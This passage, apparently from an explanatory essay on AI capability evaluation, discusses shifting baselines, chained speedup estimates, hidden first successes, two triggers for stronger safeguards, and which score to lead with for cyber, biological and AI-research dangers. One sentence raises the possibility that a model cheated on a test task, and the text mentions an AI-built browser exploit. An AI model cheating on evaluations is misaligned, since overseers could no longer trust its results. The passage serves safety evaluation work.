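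Baselines also shift as everyone adopts AI. OpenAI compares novices with people using the tools of 2021, and DeepMind compares misuse with a world without generative AI. Soon few professionals will be used to working without AI, so new timings of unaided work may describe people who are out of practice. Evaluators can keep the old timings and link later models to them by multiplying the speedups from each model to the next. If one model doubles speed over working without AI, the next is 1.8 times as fast as the first, and a third is 1.5 times as fast as the second, the third is 5.4 times as fast as working without AI. Errors accumulate too. If each of five comparisons could independently be wrong by a factor of 1.3, the total could be wrong by a factor of about 1.8.

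DeepMind considers whether other public models already offer the same ability with weaker safeguards, in which case releasing one more adds little risk. Judging only the latest step is reasonable for a single release, but a regulator should track the cumulative uplift since the fixed baseline, or small steps will add up unnoticed.

The strongest reason to limit the use of time scores is that they can hide a first success. Suppose 50 novices try a task for 40 hours without AI, and none finishes. With AI, one finishes after 30 hours. The restricted mean falls from 40 hours to 39.8, a speed-up of 1.005. An evaluator who looked only at the speed-up would dismiss what may be the most important result of the trial. No adjustment to the average fixes this, so the evaluator has to report first successes separately.

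### A combined rule

A developer could use two triggers, either of which would be enough to require stronger safeguards:

1. A model, or a person using it, completes a step that had previously kept the specified actor from causing harm, even if it took a long time.
2. The upper end of the confidence interval for speed reaches the level at which expected harm becomes unacceptable, for the specified actor, budget and number of copies.

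The developer should confirm a first success before relying on it, because the model may have cheated or the target may have been too easy. OpenAI's experts later found that the browser exploit Astra developed in 29 hours worked on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. Astra then took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. A developer can tighten security during the checks, as OpenAI did in August, so that it doesn't have to either raise the alarm before confirming the result or delay its response.

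Which score should lead depends on what limits the attacker, or the researcher, in each area:

| Danger | Leading score | What the other score adds |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on published flaws | Elapsed time from patch to working exploit, compared with the pace of patching | Whether less skilled people can now attack |
| Attacks on unknown flaws in hardened systems | Whether the model can do it without expert help | Time and cost per exploit |
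| Novices making known biological weapons | Whether they can complete the difficult steps | Number of failed attempts before a success |
| Expert biology teams | Months saved on the whole project, including waiting and repeats | Whether they can design something new |
| AI research | Pace of progress compared with a fixed period | Whether AI can replace researchers, as an earlier warning |

After a model has crossed a threshold, a different score may matter most. OpenAI has no cyber threshold above Critical, so a successor to Astra that found zero-days ten times as fast would get the same rating. Irregular estimated that Astra's successful attacks cost about a third as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol at the same price per token. If the next model cuts the cost by the same proportion, an attacker could afford about three times as many exploits, and only a score for time or cost would show the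 change.
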